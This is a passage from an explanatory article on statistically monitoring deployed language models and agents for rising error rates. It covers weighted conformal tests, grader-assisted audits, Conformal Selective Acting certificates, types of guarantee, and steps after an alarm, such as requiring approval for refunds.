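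In one experiment with survey data on medical spending, the new cases were easier and coverage rose. An ordinary test for any departure from exchangeability still raised an alarm, but the weighted test didn't. On three datasets where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted test detected the change after an average of 116 to 190 outcomes. The best version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537 to 803 at the same 1% false-alarm rate. The experiments used small neural networks on tabular data and images, so the delays may be quite different for language-model agents.

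The first four versions of the paper also left out a condition of the main theorem, which Prinster and colleagues have since added. The condition allows new cases to depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. The covariate shifts in their experiments meet this condition, but an agent that learns continuously might not, because the order of training examples can affect what a model learns.

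### Getting more from each audit

Automatic grading can make up for some of the missing audits. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model, the grader, to label many unaudited cases, then use the audits to correct its bias. Suppose the grader finds failures in 7% of 1,500 unaudited runs, and in 100 audited runs it finds six failures where people find nine. The corrected estimate is 7% + (9% − 6%) = 10%. The correction works even if the grader is poor, but then it saves little time.

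They tested this on a question-answering model that began to receive harder questions. Its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. With one audited and 15 unaudited cases per step, the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 with the audits alone. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, it came at about step 450, which is roughly a third less delay than with the audits alone. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who wants 5% would have to wait longer.

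### Releasing work only after evidence of safety

In Conformal Selective Acting (CSA), Khosravi and Huo reverse the bet, so that accumulated money is evidence that a threshold is safe. In their example, a hospital runs its own medical model, retrains it every week, and has a contract that lets at most 5% of released answers fail an automatic check.

1. Give each answer a risk score, such as one based on how far five sampled answers disagree.
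2. Choose 15 candidate thresholds and start an e-process at 1 for each.
3. Run the automatic check on every answer, including those the hospital withholds.
4. For each threshold that would have released the answer, multiply the e-process by 1 + 0.05λ if the answer passed or by 1 − 0.95λ if it failed. Earlier results determine λ.
5. Certify a threshold when its e-process reaches 30/δ, which is 600 for δ = 5%. The factor of 30 includes a correction for testing 15 thresholds.
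6. Release the next answer if its score is no higher than the highest certified threshold. If there is no certified threshold, withhold everything.

Getting the first certificate can take a long time. At a 5% limit, the published formula sets λ to only 0.055 for a model that never fails, so each pass multiplies the e-process by 1.0028. Reaching 600 then takes about 2,300 passes in a row. At a 20% limit, about 105 passes are enough. Labelled cases from before deployment can supply some of this evidence.

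The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the following holds at every moment:

selective risk ≤ α + average drift allowance + margin.

Here α is the limit, and the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of released answers. The theorem doesn't give the constants in the margin. If the leading constant were 1, the margin would be about 22 percentage points after 100 released answers and two points after 10,000. So the hospital has no guarantee that its 5% contract will hold from the start. No method could guarantee that without withholding every answer, because if the first released answer fails, the error rate is 100%.

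CSA did better in tests than the theorem requires. Khosravi and Huo replayed 480 streams from eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance and other subjects, and the measured risk never exceeded the limit. In the main comparison, CSA released between 29% and 72% of answers, while adaptive conformal inference (ACI) exceeded the limit in every stream. But seven of the eight limits in that comparison were between 10% and 25%, much looser than the hospital's 5%. The eighth, for a set of school mathematics problems, was 5%.

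In five further tests, the model kept training between rounds, for 10,300 rounds in total. CSA stayed within limits of 15% to 40% in all 100 replications and released at least half of the answers. However, the replications reused the recorded answers in shuffled order, which breaks up any gradual drift, so they provide less evidence than 100 separate deployments would.

In 16 further tests, Khosravi and Huo arranged the questions in deliberately difficult orders. CSA again never broke the limit, but in nine of the tests it released no answers. This contradicts their claim that it keeps releasing answers in every setting. Withholding every answer is a reasonable response to a severe shift, but operators should be prepared for it.

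### What the certificates depend on

CSA needs a reliable verdict after each round. An automatic check can verify arithmetic or a legal citation, but nobody may know for weeks whether an agent's refund was right. Khosravi and Huo allow checking only a random sample of rounds, which can multiply the time to a certificate by up to one over the sampled share. If one round in twenty is checked, a certificate that requires 2,300 passes could take 46,000 rounds. Khosravi and Huo leave graders that make mistakes, such as other language models, to future work.

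The risk score must also be monotone, meaning the failure rate among released answers doesn't fall when the threshold becomes more permissive. CSA relies on this when it treats every threshold below a safe one as safe. Scores based on agreement can stop being monotone if consistent mistakes become common, because the answers with the lowest risk scores could then be among the worst.

Drift is the most serious difficulty. The operator must declare an allowance for it in advance, and this allowance is added to the bound. If the operator allows for a three-point rise in the failure rate at a certified threshold, a 5% limit becomes 8% before the margin is added. Khosravi and Huo set the allowance to zero in their live tests, but in one of them the highest safe threshold fell three times during eight rounds of training.

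The basic version of CSA never withdraws a certificate, which is justified only if the highest safe threshold never falls. Another version cancels all certificates on a fixed schedule and starts again. Khosravi and Huo suggest a reset every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds under moderate shift. With a 5% limit and no labelled cases from before deployment, even a perfect model would then be unlikely to earn a certificate before the next reset. A separate alarm for rising errors would let the developer cancel certificates when there is evidence against them. Opoku and Banahene include a similar alarm in ToolChain-CRC, which can stop a run before it finishes.

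### Four kinds of guarantee

Khosravi and Huo sort guarantees by when they apply. The difference matters to an operator who has signed a contract for one particular deployment.

| Guarantee | What it promises | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | A threshold chosen from a set amount of data meets the limit with, say, 95% probability | Any error rate after conditions change | Threshold tested once on calibration data |
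| Long-run average | The average error approaches the target | Long bad stretches, including at the start | ACI |
| Valid at each single time | At any one moment, the bound holds with the stated probability | A failure at some other moment | Weighted conformal prediction |
| Anytime | With the stated probability, the bound holds at every moment | Failure of the whole guarantee in a small share of deployments | CSA |

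Suppose 100 companies each have a bound that is allowed a 5% chance of failing. If the guarantee applies to each time separately, about five companies may be over their bounds on any given day. These could be different companies each day, so all 100 might have been over at some point by the end of the year. With an anytime guarantee, only about five companies would ever go over their bounds.

Unlike an anytime bound on risk, an anytime alarm guarantees only a limit on false alarms, so silence doesn't show that the agent is safe. The error rate may have risen too recently or by too little for the test to detect it. Timans and colleagues also point out that under unknown shifts no test can guarantee that a threshold that is safe now will remain safe.

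### After an alarm

The developer should first limit what the agent can do. Refunds, deletions and messages to customers can require approval immediately, while searches continue. A stricter confidence threshold may not be enough, as Saeed and colleagues found in their simulated streams. The developer should also check past work. In the example with one audit in twenty, about 275 failed runs went unnoticed before the alarm, and some of the affected customers may still be waiting for their money.

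*Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026) describes a response in stages for agents that manage mobile networks. The system first recalibrates the agent, then fine-tunes it on recent data, then replaces it with another agent, and finally falls back on fixed rules. This order suits faults that do little damage while the system tries to repair them. For an agent that pays refunds, the safe fallback should come first, with repairs made while it is in place.

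Once the developer finds the cause, they can tell which old data are still useful. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the rules for refusing requests as places where drift can occur. Reweighting old runs can correct for a new mix of requests, but not for a booking system that now works differently.

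The new error rate should be estimated from fresh runs, chosen at random and labelled by people or a reliable check. The runs that triggered the alarm tend to exaggerate the error rate, because the alarm went off when failures happened to be frequent. If the threshold is chosen beforehand, showing with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted runs fail takes 59 runs if none of them fail, 93 if one does and 181 if four do.

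If the repair involves a new version of the agent, *RADE* (2026) recommends testing it on a fixed set of old requests and a fresh set that reflects the shift. One useful measure is the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as paying a refund instead of passing the case to a person. This measure misses changes within an outcome, so if both versions pay a refund but the new one pays the wrong amount, only a check of the amounts will reveal the error.

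The monitor then has to restart with the new error limit. If every restart gets a 5% chance of a false alarm, the total chance grows with each one. Khosravi and Huo keep the total fixed by dividing it among their resets. Divided the same way, a 5% total gives the first monitor about 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, so each later alarm needs stronger evidence.

Finally, the developer should publish the new figure with the conditions it covers, for example, "With 95% confidence, at most 5% of accepted refunds are wrong. This applies to version 12 of the agent, the March booking system, temperature 0.5 and requests in English, and is based on 181 audited runs." If the airline replaces the booking system in April, the developer should withdraw that figure the same day, without waiting for an alarm.
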